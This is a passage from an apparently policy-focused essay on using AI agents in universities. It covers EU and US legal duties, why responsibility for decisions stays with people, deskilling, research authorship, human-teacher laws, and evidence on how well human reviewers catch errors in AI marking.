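- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

AI marking and a model like GRADE clearly fit these categories. A detector applied to coursework may not, because the last category covers tests. Dropout alerts may not fit either, unless the university uses them to evaluate or steer learning. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work or improve work a person has already completed, and an AI second reader for essays might qualify. But a listed system that profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict their performance, is always high-risk.

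Universities that use a high-risk system will have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. They will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and tell applicants or students that they are using the system. Public universities will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role. A university that builds its own model, as Virginia Tech did, would also take on the supplier's duties, including risk management and technical documentation.

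These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 22 still applies during the delay, as does the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The California Institute of Technology has applicants discuss their research with an AI on video, and its admissions director wants to know whether there is "a level of joy" in the project. Faculty review the recordings, but software that inferred joy from an applicant's face would be illegal in the EU.

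US states have taken different approaches. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that covered decisions about enrolment but postponed it before it took effect, so universities there need to check the current text. California's privacy regulations also cover educational enrolment, and businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations apply only to for-profit companies, which excludes most universities, but their definition of human involvement would be useful anywhere. It requires the person to know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions don't measure how often the person changes the decision, so a university would have to collect that figure itself.

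## Which responsibilities must stay with people

Handing over a job can mean handing over the task, the authority to decide, or responsibility for the outcome. The task is the work itself, such as calculating a student's aid. Authority is the power to put the result into effect, and responsibility is the duty to answer for it afterwards.

An instructor can delegate a task and some authority to an agent, but not responsibility. For example, an instructor might delegate the task of drafting replies to extension requests, along with the authority to grant any request for up to three days. If the agent then wrongly refuses a student who was in hospital, the student will complain to the instructor, who chose the rule, set up the agent and can still grant the extension.

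The opposite arrangement is worse. A TA is responsible for defending marks that software set, but has no authority to change them and can only apologise to a student whose mark is wrong.

### The argument for human responsibility

The main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person affected by a consequential decision deserves someone who answers for it.
2. Answering for a decision means giving reasons, reconsidering it and bearing consequences if it was wrong.
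3. Present agents cannot bear consequences.
4. So a person or an organised body, such as the university, must hold the responsibility.

The first premise rests on universities' power over students. The nursing student who waited six months for Australian Catholic University to clear her could not take her results elsewhere, and she needed somebody who could explain the delay and end it.

The premise holds even when nobody has made a judgement about the individual. If a university fills an oversubscribed course by drawing names, a student who loses can still ask whether her name was in the draw, and someone has to check. The premise may be too narrow, though. A chatbot that gives the wrong withdrawal deadline makes no decision, yet a student who relies on it may end up with an F.

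The ability to give reasons does not clearly separate people from agents. Burley cites psychology experiments in which people confidently explained their choices without knowing the real causes. Some preferred a stocking because of its position on the table but gave other reasons, and some justified choosing a face they had not chosen. A language model can likewise generate a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its output. A reason helps a student when someone else can check it, as with "You have nine credits and the scholarship requires 12", whether a person or an agent wrote it.

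An agent can also reconsider, in the sense of running again with new evidence, but without that evidence a second run may achieve little. Two of the models in OpRaise's marking study nearly always repeated their own marks, so having either one re-mark an essay would usually reproduce any mistake. A useful review has to come from someone who could judge the case differently and has the authority to change the result.

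Agents clearly fall short in bearing consequences. A university can retrain an agent or switch it off, which may prevent the next mistake. But the agent has no money to refund, no job to lose and no legal status that would let a student sue it. This is true whether or not AI is conscious. Burley distinguishes agency that involves deliberation from the mere capacity to produce effects, which institutions and software both have. A judge could order Adelphi to clear a student's record even though a university has no mind of its own.

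Lawmakers could change part of this by requiring insurance for every agent. A wronged student might then receive compensation without suing anyone, but whoever paid the premiums would bear the cost, and somebody would still have to correct the student's transcript.

The weakest point is the claim that being answerable requires consequences. Lecturers rarely suffer much for a wrong mark, so if "consequences" means punishment, the claim describes an ideal more than normal university life. It is more convincing if consequences include small burdens, such as re-marking the script and admitting the error to the student. These give a lecturer some reason to be careful beforehand, though a lecturer with 300 scripts may hardly feel them.

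### Can the institution answer without anyone deciding?

Under this conclusion, an organised body can hold the responsibility, so a person need not decide every case. Registration systems already turn away students who lack a prerequisite. The registrar answers for these refusals, though no one considers them individually. If an agent applied the same rule just as reliably, there seems to be little reason for a clerk to approve each refusal.

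This objection is right about rule-bound decisions, but people still have some work to do. A university can pay compensation as an institution, but a member of staff has to reopen the file. If an appeal form sends the case back to the same agent, the student gets a reply without a real reconsideration. Some office must have access to the file, the power to change the result and enough time to do so.

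Staff can find the time to review an agent's decisions if few students appeal. Suppose an agent decides 10,000 cases, 3% of the students ask for a review, and each review takes 40 minutes. The reviews would take 200 hours of staff time, whereas deciding all 10,000 cases by hand at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300. If a university sets aside no time for the reviews, its staff are responsible for the decisions in name only.

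When a decision involves academic judgement, the person who reconsiders it must also be able to exercise that judgement, for example by marking the essay whose mark is in question. The university therefore has to keep people who can do this work, even if they no longer do most of it. For some decisions, data-protection law also requires a person to be meaningfully involved, as the previous section explained.

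### When the agent makes fewer mistakes

Insisting on a human decision can harm students. Suppose aid officers get 5% of 10,000 awards wrong and a well-tested agent gets 2% wrong. Keeping the decision with the officers would produce 500 wrong awards instead of 200. The extra 300 students would probably care more about getting the right amount than about whether a person calculated it.

The objection is a strong argument against reserving decisions for people, but not against keeping people responsible for them, because the agent can calculate the awards while the aid office remains responsible for them. Appeals would reduce the errors in either case. If half of the students with wrong awards notice and staff correct 90% of those cases, the number of wrong awards falls from 200 to 110 when the agent calculates them and from 500 to 275 when officers do.

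The total number of errors doesn't show which students they affect. If most of the agent's 200 mistakes involve students whose parents have recently died or lost a job, a small group is getting worse service so that everyone else can get better service. The university could send those cases to an officer from the start and let the agent handle the rest.

Accuracy also has to be measurable. An aid award has a correct amount and a programming exam has a reference solution, but an original essay has neither, and AI has marked essays less reliably than code. Misconduct cases are harder still, because often nobody can find out for certain whether the student cheated. A claim that an agent judges such cases better than a panel may therefore be impossible to test.

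If a university keeps a human decision-maker who is less accurate than an AI agent at calculations or other checkable decisions, it should have to justify the extra errors. For contested judgements, there is not yet enough evidence to object to human decision-makers on grounds of accuracy.

### Work that matters because a person does it

Another reason to keep some work with people is that its value depends partly on a particular person doing it. This would apply even if an agent made no mistakes and the university answered for everything it did. For example, an agent could phrase a reference letter better, but an employer reads the letter because a professor who knows the student is willing to stand behind it. The "social contract" in OpRaise's focus groups suggests that marking can be similar.

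Burley makes a good case against treating human work as better in general. Few airline passengers would pay extra for a pilot to fly manually the whole way, because the autopilot helps them feel safe. Students would not pay extra for tired markers or slow replies either. The white paper expects wealthy universities to keep selling mentoring, networks and the chance to study with particular people, while poorer ones rely more on automation. If so, the students with the fewest connections would lose most of the human contact that helps them form connections.

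AI might instead lead students to seek more human contact. Western Governors University (WGU), an online university, found that users of its AI helper were 1.8 times more likely to contact an instructor during working hours. WGU attributes this to students getting unstuck at night and arriving with better questions. But students who ask a chatbot for help may be more likely to seek help in general. At Maryland, users of the AI tutor were more likely than other students to report asking instructors fewer questions. Neither comparison can show what effect the software had.

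The argument is strongest for mentoring, references and difficult conversations, where the relationship is much of the benefit. It is a weak reason to keep routine paperwork with people, because students who need an enrolment certificate at midnight mostly care about getting it. Some students would choose a machine even for conversation. At NYU Stern, some anxious students found an oral exam with an AI easier than a usual exam.

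### Losing the skill to supervise

People who stop doing a task may become worse at noticing when an agent does it badly. In a white paper, Burley raises this concern about teachers who delegate feedback, researchers who delegate literature reviews and administrators who come to depend on automated analysis. Burley argues the point but does not test it, and the best evidence comes from outside universities.

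In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. Patients or workloads may also have changed between the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

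Evidence from aviation is more mixed. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

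If office work is similar, an adviser who relies on an agent will remember how to enter a withdrawal but may stop thinking about the student's visa. That would make the adviser worse at supervising the agent, because supervision consists largely of noticing such things.

Not every lost skill matters, though. Few statisticians need to calculate a standard deviation by hand. Deskilling also has causes other than AI. Burley draws on the sociologist James Hughes, who traces it to a longer history of standardising courses and splitting teaching into separate tasks. AI can also sharpen attention, as TAs said FeedbackWriter did.

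The risk that advisers lose skills by delegating supports regular practice more than a ban on delegation. An adviser could prepare every tenth case without the agent and lose about a tenth of the time saved. Comparing the adviser's work on those cases with the agent's would also test the agent. New advisers need a longer period of unaided work because they have not yet learned the skills.

### Research as a test case

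These arguments are harder to defend in research because agents can already do much of the work. They can search the literature, write code and analyse data. Robotic laboratories at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Liverpool choose new experiments from earlier results and run them continuously.

Burley distinguishes an "AI grad student", which carries out a project that a person has set, from an "AI Principal Investigator", which would find its own research question and take the project through to publication. In 2025 Burley considered the AI Principal Investigator largely speculative. A principal investigator (PI) leads a research project and answers for it. Better agents can take over more of a PI's tasks, but that does not make them able to answer for the results.

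Publishers' rules on authorship already leave responsibility for a paper with people. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise it, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. An agent might meet the first two conditions, but the committee says journals should not list AI as an author because AI cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, adds that AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

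One objection to listing only people as authors is that it may misrepresent who did the work. Authorship has traditionally combined credit with responsibility, but the two separate when an agent designs the analysis. Under the ICMJE's approach, authors disclose how they used AI and remain responsible for what it produced. This is less tidy than a byline that covers everything, but more honest than naming the software as an author or hiding its use.

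Human co-authors do not check all of each other's work. A statistician, for example, may be unable to judge a colleague's chemistry. The ICMJE therefore expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for the other parts, so that readers' questions can reach the right person. If an agent did the statistics, no co-author is already responsible for them, so one of the human authors has to take on that responsibility.

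Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis*, discussed earlier, shows how hard this can be. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step of the agents' work. Even if all 30 had been right, the true error rate could have been as high as about 10%. Random errors at that rate might barely change an average over 1,955 results, but they could matter much more for a finding that depends on a handful of papers.

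A PI does not have to repeat all the agent's work, but some checks are hard to skip:

- **Permission to use the data.** People who agreed to an interview with a university researcher may not have agreed to let an outside company's AI process the transcript.
- **What the agent left out.** Suppose it screens 5,000 abstracts and rejects 4,800. If the PI rereads 300 of the rejected ones and finds no mistakes, up to about 1% of the rejections could still be wrong. That is 48 missing studies, a lot beside the 200 it kept.
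- **The sources behind the main claims.** The PI should read these in full, since a real paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it.
- **The code.** A good test is to run it on invented data with a known answer. If the PI builds in a difference of five points between two groups, the code should find about five.
- **The analyses that did not make the paper.** If an agent tries 20 independent analyses where no effect exists, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5% level is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The PI needs the full log as well as the successful result.

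The PI also has to decide whether the results justify the conclusion. An agent can propose the wording, but the PI will have to defend the conclusion, correct it or retract the paper. A PI who cannot explain why the analysis excluded a group of patients is not ready to sign off on the paper.

### Laws that require a human teacher

Some American laws already reserve teaching posts for people. California began with its community colleges, where the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2370* (2024) requires the instructor of record for a course to be "a person" with the minimum qualifications for the post. The section it added to state law does not mention AI.

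An April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *CA AB2370* (2024) went much further. It would have barred AI from replacing faculty in teaching students and interacting with them regularly, and allowed it only as a "peripheral tool" to support faculty. The final law dropped those limits. According to Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI*, it does not address AI grading or tutoring.

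California has since extended the rule twice. A 2025 amendment, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 241* (2025), covers community-college counsellors, librarians, administrators and several other posts, and states that staff may use AI tools to assist in their work. Counsel Stack's *California § 87359.2* (2026) gives the amendment's effective date as 1 January 2026. The governor approved a similar law for California State University on 27 August 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026), it covers professors, lecturers, librarians, counsellors and coaches, and also permits AI assistance. The text sets no starting date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws approved in 2026.

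The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201*, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a qualified individual to teach each community-college course. A course may not use AI "as the sole source of instruction" in place of a faculty member, but faculty may use AI to augment their teaching. Paul Jacobs, a state representative who opposed the bill, called it too vague to work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says*. Jacobs has a point, because if an agent did nearly all the teaching and a lecturer posted one message a week, AI would arguably not be the sole source.

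California's rule has a similar gap. A college could make one qualified person the instructor of record for 30 sections in which agents do most of the work. The rule would ensure that each student had a responsible person to complain to, but not that this person knew anything about the student's work.

The laws are also largely preventive. KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026) reported few examples of Cal State trying to replace faculty with AI. A $17 million contract with OpenAI had alarmed the bill's supporters. The bill's author, Senator Sabrina Cervantes, said in an analysis by the California Assembly Higher Education Committee that the university had ratified the contract without faculty consent.

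The California Faculty Association, a union, co-sponsored the 2026 law. In a press release on the signing from Senator Sabrina Cervantes's office, the labour leader Lorena Gonzalez said there was "no question" that students learn best from human educators. The Harvard tutoring trial, though short, gives reason to doubt this. A better defence of these laws is that someone must answer for the course, which would still hold if AI tutors improved further.

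### The federal rule on contact with instructors

Under a federal rule, online courses normally count as distance education only if they support "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructors. Otherwise they are likely to count as correspondence courses. WCET, an association for digital learning, explains in *What is “Regular and Substantive Interaction”?* (2022) that an institution loses access to federal student aid if more than half of its courses are correspondence courses, or if more than half of its students enrol in them. Third Way's *Aiming for Innovation and Student Protections in College Accreditation* describes a modern correspondence course in which students watch recorded lectures, take automatically graded quizzes and cannot ask a professor a question.

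The definitions appear in the eCFR's *§ 600.2 Definitions*, the online text of the federal regulations. An instructor is "an individual responsible for delivering course content" who meets the qualifications set by the institution's accreditor, the agency that vouches for its quality. Substantive interaction means engaging students in teaching, learning and assessment, including at least two of the following:

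- direct instruction
- assessing coursework or giving feedback on it
- giving information or answering questions about the course content
- leading a group discussion of the content
- another teaching activity that the accreditor has approved

To make the interaction regular, the institution must offer it on a predictable schedule that suits the length and content of the course. The institution must also monitor how students are doing and make an instructor responsible for contacting them promptly when they need help or ask for it.

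When an agent in an online course answers questions at any hour and grades the weekly quizzes, neither activity counts as interaction with an instructor. If the instructor comments on two essays and answers questions about the content in a scheduled weekly session, the course has two of the listed activities. The agent can watch for students who have stopped submitting work, but an instructor has to be responsible for contacting them. Students' time with the agent may still count as "academic engagement", a separate category that includes interactive computer-assisted instruction. The regulation does not mention feedback that an agent drafts and an instructor approves, so a college that relies on such feedback would be wise to ask its accreditor whether it counts.

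The rule mainly guarantees students an opportunity for contact. In guidance that WCET reported in 2022, the Department of Education accepted scheduled office hours as part of regular interaction even if no student came. But it said direct instruction must be live, so a recorded lecture does not qualify.

Third Way warned in 2026 that the U.S. Department of Education might remove the line between distance and correspondence education. The department published its draft rule, *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), in August, and the summary of changes in it does not include the definitions of these two terms. *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026) reported on 29 October that the department had made "no substantive changes" to that draft, so the requirement for human instructors appears to have survived.

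Most of the new rule could take effect on 1 July 2027, and accreditors may still revise their standards in response, according to Dowd (2026), a policy specialist at WCET. Those standards determine who is qualified to teach. An accreditor could make it easier for a teaching assistant to count as an instructor, but the federal definition would still require the instructor to be an individual.

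## How human oversight works and when it fails

A law requiring a human instructor for every course can't make that instructor notice an agent's mistakes. Whether they do depends on when they see the agent's work, how long they have to review it and what happens to them if they disagree with it.

### Approving, monitoring and stopping

Under prior approval, nothing the agent produces takes effect until a person approves it. The Canvas agent works this way. Under monitoring, the agent acts first, and a person watches, samples or reverses its actions. Prior approval can catch a mistake before it reaches a student, but the student has to wait for the approver. Monitoring is quicker and suits actions that are easy to undo, such as renewing a library loan.

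Sampling means checking only some of the finished cases, preferably chosen at random. It shows how often the agent makes mistakes but leaves most of them in place. If 200 of 10,000 records are wrong, a clerk who checks a random 10% will come across about 20 of them.

Whoever monitors an agent also needs the power to stop it. Suppose an agent sends 200 notices an hour with the wrong registration date, and someone checks its work every four hours. As many as 800 students could get the wrong date before anyone notices. If only the vendor can switch the agent off, the number keeps rising until the vendor does so. After the agent is stopped, someone has to find out which jobs it left half finished.

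*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. All three labels come from software that produces a single output for a person to judge. An agent may take dozens of steps, and an approver who sees only the final draft may be unable to tell that the agent looked up the wrong student at the start. Asking for approval at every step is no better if people start approving without reading. Approval usually works best just before the agent sends a message or changes a record, on a screen that also shows the student number and the source of each fact.

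### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs competence, information, time, authority and an incentive to correct errors. For example, a financial aid officer who approves awards calculated by an agent must know the rules well enough to recognise a wrong award. The officer needs the family's documents as well as the agent's total, and several minutes per case to read them. The officer must also be able to change the award without being worse off for doing so.

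Universities can easily overlook the last condition. If approving takes one click and rejecting means filling in a form, the software discourages disagreement. If managers count cases closed per day, careful officers look slow. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

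*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list in more abstract terms: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes attention, so a marker with full authority and all the right documents can still fail when too tired to concentrate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. This is a problem for universities because approving a machine's output all day is dull.

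Human oversight failed for lack of authority in Britain in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### Greek teachers and a mark of 5 out of 10

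Even people with the competence, information and authority to correct a wrong mark may leave much of the error in place. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a piece of student work in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Half the teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI grading system had.

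The researchers also varied the direction of the error. Each exercise had five answers, and a list showed which were correct. With four correct answers the fair mark was 8, so a 5 was too harsh. With one correct answer the fair mark was 2, so a 5 was too lenient. Each teacher saw one of the four combinations and entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The researchers measured how far that mark was from the fair one.

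| Fair mark | Average remaining error, "colleague" label | Average remaining error, "AI" label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 is too harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 2 (the 5 is too lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label. This figure is based on an estimated difference of 0.30, adjusted for the teachers' subject, region and background. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20, or 14%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

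When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone does not show that the label was harmless. But when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

The label is arguably a smaller problem than how much of the error teachers left uncorrected. A teacher who left the suggested 5 unchanged would have had an error of 3. On average, teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark removed only a little over half of the error, and those who saw a lenient mark removed about a third. Both groups had a list showing which answers were right. Because no group marked the work without a suggestion, the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from the wrong mark and how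 much from teachers giving credit for other things.

### Why the harsh mark survived

Goulas and colleagues think teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. Teachers gave a harsh AI the benefit of the doubt, but not a lenient one. After entering a mark, each teacher rated the grader's ability, responsibility, fairness, intentions and reasoning. When the grader was harsh, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the perceptions overlap and the team analysed each one separately.

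This explanation is less certain than the main result. The paper says the AI label raised perceived ability when the mark was harsh, but this is hard to reconcile with its report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both cases, with a smaller gap when the mark was harsh. The ratings also came after the marks, so a teacher who had just left a harsh mark mostly unchanged may have rated the grader highly to justify that decision.

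General enthusiasm for AI seems an unlikely cause, since the teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. But the effect was clear only among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between groups are uncertain, so they are a poor basis for choosing who should review AI marks.

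### What carries over to universities

A lecturer marking an essay has no list of right and wrong answers, so they might rely more on the AI's mark or trust their own reading more. The Greek teachers also had almost 20 years' experience on average, far more than a typical TA, and they were filling in a seven-minute survey with no real student waiting for a grade. The error of three marks out of ten was also large, equivalent to 30 out of 100, whereas the average gap between AI and human marks in OpRaise's psychology essays was between five and eight.

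A better reason for universities to take the study seriously is that OpRaise's models, compared with human markers, were harshest on the strongest essays. If lecturers accepted harsh AI marks as readily as these teachers did, the best students would lose the most marks.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos registered a follow-up study, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), in which they planned to give about 1,500 teachers no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with a short explanation. Some of the AI marks would be right, to test whether teachers can tell good advice from bad. The registration lists no results. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the team is also developing training that shows teachers how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong, because Megalokonomou thinks telling people that AI makes mistakes isn't enough.

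### Automation bias in other work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission). For example, an adviser makes an error of omission by never calling a struggling student because the risk model did not flag that student. The Greek experiment tested only errors of commission.

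Doctors are prone to it too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The paper also describes another medical study in which bad advice reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. This fits the large errors that Greek teachers left in place under the "colleague" label.

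In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold, much as a mark falls on one side of a pass line. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But in about 7% of the AI-aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. Some of them might have changed their answers anyway, since people are not perfectly consistent. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

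How often people follow incorrect AI advice depends heavily on the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public and found that both groups followed incorrect advice in fewer than one case in ten.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to office checking by asking 2,784 online workers whether an AI had copied the right emissions figure from a company's table. The workers caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that they had to apply the written rules to see. A registrar's clerk might similarly notice a mistyped date but miss an exemption that the agent failed to apply.

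Half of the workers also had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures and missed more errors than the workers who only had to click "incorrect". Their accuracy was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A university that requires a written reason for every override should expect fewer overrides, both warranted and mistaken. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, but it was only £0.75 and went only to the top 10%. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

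### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. They defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. The second is that the policies give false comfort, because an agency can adopt doubtful software, point to the person checking it and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green found that training and explanations have a limited effect.

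Green's alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then review both, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In a university, a department that wanted AI to propose marks might plant mistakes in some proposed marks, test how many its markers catch, and take the results to the academic senate.

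Much of the research available to Green concerned older prediction tools, such as risk scores used in criminal courts. A language model that shows its working may be easier to check. The later experiments mostly support the first criticism, but they don't show that review is worthless. The Greek teachers removed a fair part of the error, and Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists did better with AI than without it. The second criticism holds even if review catches some mistakes, because a university that counts on review to catch all of them will accept worse software than it should. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) similarly states that a system needing frequent intervention to avoid harm should not go into service until its developers have fixed it.

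### How many errors a review leaves

Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 marks and 200 of them are wrong. A department could have staff glance at every mark, or have them look more closely at 2,000 flagged by software. The detection rates below are invented.

| Review | Staff time | Wrong marks caught | Wrong marks left | Wrong marks if reviewers also spoil 1% of the correct marks they see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
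| All 10,000, one minute each, 60% of errors caught | 167 hours | 120 | 80 | 178 |
| 2,000 flagged marks containing 140 errors, three minutes each, 85% caught | 100 hours | 119 | 81 | 100 |
| 2,000 flagged marks chosen no better than by chance, three minutes each, 85% caught | 100 hours | 34 | 166 | 186 |

Looking more closely at the flagged fifth takes 60% of the time of a full review and leaves almost the same number of errors if the flags are good, but twice as many if they are useless. To match the full review, the flagged fifth has to contain about 70% of the errors.

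The last column changes the comparison because reviewers can also make correct marks wrong, and they have fewer chances to do so when they check fewer marks. A full review includes 9,800 correct marks. If reviewers spoil just 1% of these, they add 98 errors, and 167 hours of work reduces the number of wrong marks only from 200 to 178.

A detection rate of 60% may also be optimistic for a one-minute check. Beck and colleagues' workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. If the wrong marks were as hard to spot as the mistakes that workers had to apply rules to find, reviewers would catch 31% of them and miss 138.

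Real reviewers also encounter errors much less often than participants in these experiments did. Every Greek teacher saw a wrong mark, and four of the seven tables that counted in Beck and colleagues' experiment contained a mistake. Here, one mark in 50 is wrong, and someone who has just approved 49 correct marks in a row may not check the next one very carefully.

### Can software find the marks worth checking?

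One way to choose which marks staff should check is to have several models mark the same work and flag the items on which they disagree. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested this at Durham University with five AI models. On 1,151 school and textbook physics questions, the 20% of items with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total marking error. If staff marked those items, the average error on the items left to the models would be about half the average for the full set.

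If the flags in the example covered 59% of the wrong marks, reviewers would check 118 of them and catch about 100. About 100 wrong marks would remain, more than after the full review. The comparison is rough because Yeadon and colleagues measured the size of errors rather than the number of wrong marks, and because the answers came from an older AI model, not from students.

Choosing items for review by model disagreement did not work for every task. For computer-generated plots, it did no better than choosing at random, although the models marked plots well. For essays, it did worse. Yeadon and colleagues explain that when a question has one right answer and two models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. But two different marks for an essay can both be defensible. The human markers in their essay data barely agreed on which scripts were better (an average rank correlation of 0.05),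 so a reviewer would have had no stable mark to check against.

As with the review rule in NYU Stern's oral exam, errors that all the models share go unflagged. On 13 of the physics questions, all five models gave full marks to a plausible but wrong answer. When the researchers supplied a false solution, every model gave zero to a fully correct answer on five questions. A typing mistake in an answer key could therefore produce hundreds of wrong marks without any being flagged. Having a second person check the key takes a few minutes and may be the most effective oversight in the process for the time it takes.

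A department should also check a random sample of the marks that the software did not flag. Checking 500 marks at three minutes each would take 25 hours, well under the 67 hours saved in the example. Reviewers would find about three errors in the sample if the flags were good, and eight or nine if they were useless. The higher count would give the department reason to stop relying on the software.

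### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this approach reduced over-reliance, and it is one of the few remedies Green considered promising. The TAs in Mahinpei and colleagues' trial worked in this order, so it is practical in a course, but the trial did not test whether it prevented mistakes.

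The system has to record the reviewer's first answer. The pathologists had also judged every image alone first, but the AI's estimate still influenced their final answer almost as much as their own first estimate did. If a marker can change a 68 after seeing the AI's 58 and leave no record, much of the benefit of marking independently is lost. The system should save both marks and send work to someone else when the gap is large. Like other checks that involve doing the work twice, this saves little or no time, so it makes sense mainly for final marks near a grade boundary, misconduct cases, or a random sample of everything else.

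Explanations are less dependable. They can increase over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a link to the exact clause in the fee rules makes an answer about fees easy to check. A fluent paragraph on why an essay deserves 58 probably doesn't make the mark much easier to check, because the marker still has to read the essay.

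There is good evidence that random audits can detect a change in the AI. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Having the AI re-mark a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five scoring shifts the study recorded. A department could do this before every marking period at almost no cost. Averaging repeated marks from the same model made the scores more stable but no more accurate, so the department also needs human marks for comparison. The EDPS suggests reviewing a set share of a system's decision logs, such as 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. An audit of complaints alone would miss students whose marks were too high.

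Planting errors is a good way to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, but it hasn't been shown to help them catch more. The EDPS checklist recommends introducing simulated mistakes regularly to keep people alert, but cites no trial showing that this works. If a department plants 50 wrong marks among the real ones and reviewers catch 30, their detection rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The planted marks should include mistakes that are hard to spot, since reviewers who catch every swapped digit may still miss a misapplied rule. Staff should know that the department does this, and someone has to remove every planted mark before results go out.

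Showing people bad output at the start may not be enough to improve their oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people's early experience with a system strongly shaped their later behaviour. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who began with three wrong suggestions did no better afterwards than those who began with three right ones.

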